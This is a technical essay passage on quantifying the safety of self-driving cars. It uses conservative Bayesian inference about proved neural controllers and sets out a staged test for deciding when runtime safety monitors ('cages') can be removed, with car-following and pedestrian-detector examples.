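A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would cover 74,000 hours in less than three months. The prior belief reduces the testing needed, but only until the first real failure. One failure shows that the system was not perfect, and testing alone then takes about 47 million hours, with no second failure, to give 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour.

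The general method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference updates a prior belief with data, and that belief normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend so much detail. The conservative version needs only a few statements, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this goal", and calculates the worst conclusion that any prior belief consistent with them could give.

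Zhao and colleagues applied this method to fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. One who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million, so this method can also be stricter than the classical one.

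A single fatality greatly increases the mileage needed, even though this version of the method doesn't assume perfection. To support a claim of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles, the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need about 190 million miles with no fatalities and 3.9 billion with one. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal in the prior belief, however long the test.

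### Where would a 99 per cent belief come from?

The weakest part of this approach is the number it takes as input. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar systems with similar proofs that turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such figures, including how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. The verification competitions now provide some data on errors in verifiers, but none on whether proved systems behave safely on the road.

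A formula from their 1993 paper shows how long a track record would have to be. For an observer who starts with no opinion, $n$ successes in a row justify a belief of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

that the next attempt will also succeed. Ten successes leave a doubt of 1 in 12. To get down to 1 per cent, a manufacturer would need 98 proved products whose proofs all held up in service. This assumes that the products are alike, whereas a single change of sensor or network design could make them differ in a way that matters.

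For this reason, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that the conservative results can be too cautious. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

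The value of $q$ should still be stated, because a manufacturer that relies on a proof to remove a cage has in effect decided that $q$ is small enough, whether or not it writes the figure down. If experts disagree about whether the doubt is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, the table shows that the difference amounts to about 750,000 hours of testing.

### A cage can be "possibly perfect" too

The same reasoning applies to the cage. Suppose an unproved network fails $10^{-4}$ times per hour, and there is a 99 per cent chance that its cage catches every such failure. If the doubt about the cage is independent of the network's failure rate, the expected rate is at most $10^{-4} \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$ per hour, even if a flawed cage catches nothing. Doubt about the proof contributes the same $10^{-6}$ to the expected rate of a proved network without a cage. If the manufacturer keeps both the cage and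 the proof, and the two doubts are independent, the expected rate falls to $10^{-8}$.

Doubts about the proof and the cage are rarely independent. In car following, for example, both may assume the same radar accuracy and braking power. If shared assumptions account for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% doubt, the expected rate with both is about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, and removing the cage raises it only to $10^{-6}$. A cage that shares the proof's assumptions is therefore the easiest to give up, while one with its own sensor and method of judging danger adds much more protection.

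In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for keeping guards. They hold that engineers must thoroughly understand a critical component before relying on it, and that this is infeasible for learned components. They recommend trusting such components as little as possible and guarding them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional enough for strong assurance. They concede that the guards for a self-driving car usually need machine learning themselves to perceive other road users. The premise that learned components cannot be thoroughly understood is strongest for large perception networks and less convincing for a network with four inputs whose output a verifier has bounded over the whole input range.

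A related framework, Assurance 2.0, requires a safety case to deal openly with its "defeaters", the reasons the argument might be wrong. For a proof, these would include an incomplete specification, an error in the verifier, a compiler that changes the arithmetic, and a road surface outside the assumed limits. Each defeater is part of $q$ or $r$, so an assessor can also use the list to help judge whether a figure such as 1 per cent is believable.

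### Who checks the assumptions?

A proof holds only under its assumptions, and some of them can become false during a journey. If the car has to check them as it drives, removing the output cage only replaces one runtime monitor with another. The designs in earlier sections support this, since even the proved controllers needed a watchdog timer or a comparison between predicted and measured position.

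Engineers can make some of a proof's assumptions true by design. If the software limits each of a controller's four inputs to a fixed range before the network reads them, the network never receives an input outside the range the proof covers. A limited value may no longer match the real distance, however, so this doesn't guarantee that the claim about the car holds. Other assumptions fail so rarely that checking them at runtime would add little. If an assumption's failure causes harm once in a billion hours, that failure accounts for 1 per cent of the harm the target allows, and the manufacturer could accept that.

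A defender of proofs can also point out that cages, like proofs, depend on assumptions. The braking rule described earlier assumes a maximum deceleration for the car in front, and usually nothing in the car checks that figure. Demanding a monitor for every assumption of a proof but none for the assumptions of a cage would be inconsistent. Monitoring every monitor would require an endless series, so designers have to stop somewhere, and the hazard-rate bound gives them a basis for deciding where.

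An assumption monitor may also do less harm than an output cage. Leaving the verified domain is not yet an emergency, so the monitor can often respond gradually. The National Academies recommend that a car in unfamiliar conditions respond this way, by slowing down and leaving more space around the unknown object. In the example with one exit per 1,000 hours, a monitor that makes 99.5 per cent of the exits harmless reduces the first product from $10^{-5}$ to the permitted $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

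These replies show that replacing an output check with a proof does make a difference, because the new monitor can be simpler and never overrules a safe command. But they don't establish that a car can do without runtime monitoring, and they help little with cameras. Recognising that an image lies outside the verified domain is the same unsolved problem as recognising unfamiliar images, with miss rates far above 0.5 per cent.

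### Counting accidents instead

A manufacturer could make its safety argument without proofs or cages by showing that its cars cause less harm than human drivers. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. In July 2025, it announced that it had passed 100 million miles without a human driver.

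Such distances are long enough to compare rates of common accidents, but too short to compare rates of deaths. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, they would have about 100 in 100 million miles. A fleet that had only 50 would clearly be doing better, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But at the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34 per cent chance of causing none over that distance.

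The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. The human figure is a national average that includes country roads and motorways, while a taxi fleet may drive mostly in cities at low speed. Under the strict rule, each software update also resets the evidence to zero. Daniels and Tudor add that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. For example, hours driven by a fleet of new cars provide little evidence about sensors that degrade after five years.

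Zhao and colleagues warn against the popular shortcut of extrapolating from the decline in how often human drivers have to take over from the software. They consider such trends useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as the basis of a safety claim.

A more basic weakness of operating statistics is that, if the cars drove with their cages switched on, the statistics measure the function and the cage together. A fleet may have an excellent record because its cages prevented a crash every week. The cages' logs can show these interventions, which the accident count leaves out.

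### A staged test for removal

The manufacturer should start with the cage active and record every decision the cage makes, including decisions not to intervene. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) says that such a log should contain the software version, the driving conditions, and the monitor's input and output. Someone then has to judge each decision by a rule fixed in advance.

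When the cage does nothing, the next few seconds usually show whether it should have acted. But if it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Analysts therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, for instance by simulating the other road users. Terrosi and colleagues had an easier task in their simulation. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed exactly the same actions with it. In a fresh run, a single false alarm would have slowed the car, and it might then never have encountered the hazard.

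Analysts can sort the interventions by cause as well as by need.

| Intervention | What follows |
|---|---|
| Needed, inside the verified domain | The proof or one of its assumptions is wrong; the test stops |
| Needed, outside the verified domain | It counts towards the harm from exits |
| Needed because of a sensor or hardware fault | The car needs another defence before the cage can go |
| Needless | It counts as harm done by the cage |

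Salako and Muhammad show why the log must separate false alarms from missed hazards. They imagine an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a monitor is accurate enough but has no evidence about which kind of error it makes. The monitor then raises one false alarm. A very sceptical assessor could have believed that an accurate monitor would only ever miss hazards, so this one false alarm reduces the justified confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "one error", the same calculation implies that a limited number of further successes would restore it, so the less detailed log leads to a less cautious answer. The remedy is evidence, gathered beforehand, that both kinds of error have at least some small probability. The analysis assumes that the analysts' judgements are correct, which is optimistic for reconstructed events.

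In the next stage, the cage runs silently, recording its interventions without carrying them out. This is the only stage that shows how the function behaves by itself, and it exposes people to the risk under investigation, so it needs other protection, such as a test track, a trained safety driver or an emergency limit set further out than the cage's. The manufacturer can then compare the two hazard rates. With the notation used earlier, the rate is $\lambda$ without the cage and $\lambda m + \varphi h$ with it, where $m$ is the share of failures that the cage misses, $\varphi$ its rate of needless interventions and $h$ the share of those that are dangerous. Removing the cage makes the car safer if

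$$\lambda\,(1 - m) < \varphi\,h$$

Suppose the cage intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and one in 1,000 of those interventions is dangerous. It then causes $10^{-6}$ dangerous situations per hour. If the function alone fails $5 \times 10^{-7}$ times per hour, the car is safer without the cage, even if the cage catches every failure. But that failure rate is still above the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour. Removing the cage is justified only if the car is safer without it and the function meets the target alone, so in this case the manufacturer should improve the function or replace the cage with a better one.

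With a 1 per cent doubt about the proof, the silent stage must run for about 74,000 hours inside the verified domain without an intervention being needed. If 1 per cent of exits from that domain are harmful, exits must occur less than once in 200,000 hours, and showing this takes about 600,000 hours without an exit. That is a fiftieth of what testing alone would take. A further 300 harmless exits, staged on a test track or in a good simulator, would support the 1 per cent figure for harmful exits. These numbers mix expected rates with 95 per cent limits, so they indicate only the scale of the evidence needed.

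The fleet should grow in steps. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small early deployment limits the risk and its safe operation justifies a larger one. For the reasons above, this works well after a proof. With a prior doubt of 1 per cent, the chance of a failure in the next stage is at most about 1 in 400, even if that stage adds as many hours as the fleet has already run without failure. An observer with no prior belief would put that chance at one half.

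### What brings the cage back

Because the silent cage is still installed, reactivating it takes only a software setting. The safety case should state the conditions for reactivation before the cage goes silent, so that nobody has to negotiate them after an incident. The cage should be reactivated if its intervention was needed even once inside the verified domain, or if the rate of exits from that domain exceeds the limit. Retraining should also reactivate it automatically, since the checksum of the new weights won't match that of the verified version.

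The manufacturer may not have to repeat the whole test after retraining. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version carries over to a new version or a new city. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. This is because the assessor began with a strong prior belief in the old version's favour, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Running the verifier again on the new weights could support the stronger belief directly. After a move to a city with icy roads, the proof's limits on braking would have to change first.

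### A car-following controller

The car-following network of Kuutti and colleagues is a good candidate for the staged test. The proof would have to show that the network always brakes at least as hard as its cage would require, with a margin for rounding.

The silent cage tests this claim at every step. At ten steps a second, 74,000 hours give about 2.7 billion comparisons, and the number of disagreements should be zero. A single disagreement would point to a fault in the proof, the compiled program or the hardware, even if no other car was near.

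Neither the network nor the cage guarantees that the car never hits the one in front. The cage's thresholds may be too low for a wet road, and a proof that the network stays within them would have the same weakness. Removing the cage therefore makes the car no worse in this respect, but meeting the target of $10^{-7}$ also requires a proof about the car's motion over time. If the cage measures distance with the same radar as the network, a faulty reading affects both, so removing the cage loses no protection against such faults. If the cage has a separate sensor, the manufacturer should keep at least the comparison between the two sensors.

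On these terms, the output check could be removed. The car would still have its fallback, its watchdog timer and a check on whether it moves as the model predicts.

### A pedestrian detector

The bound doesn't help for SMIRK. No proof covers its operational domain, so $q$ is 1 and the hazard rate equals the detector's failure rate. Showing a rate below $10^{-7}$ again takes 30 million hours, and people would have to establish what the camera saw in each doubtful case. A silent cage can't do this for them, because SMIRK's anomaly detector acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian and therefore doesn't log pedestrians the network missed. Finding those takes a second sensor or human reviewers.

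The log can still show whether this cage does more good than harm. Suppose that in 10,000 hours the silent cage would have cancelled 45 ghost brakings and 5 brakings for real pedestrians. If one in 1,000 ghost brakings is dangerous, and the driver fails to brake for one real pedestrian in ten, the cage would have prevented 0.045 dangerous situations and caused 0.5. The car would be safer without this cage, which would justify removing it, but this wouldn't show that the detector is safe enough to work without any cage. The manufacturer would need a different one, preferably one that can add braking and that measures distance with its own sensor.
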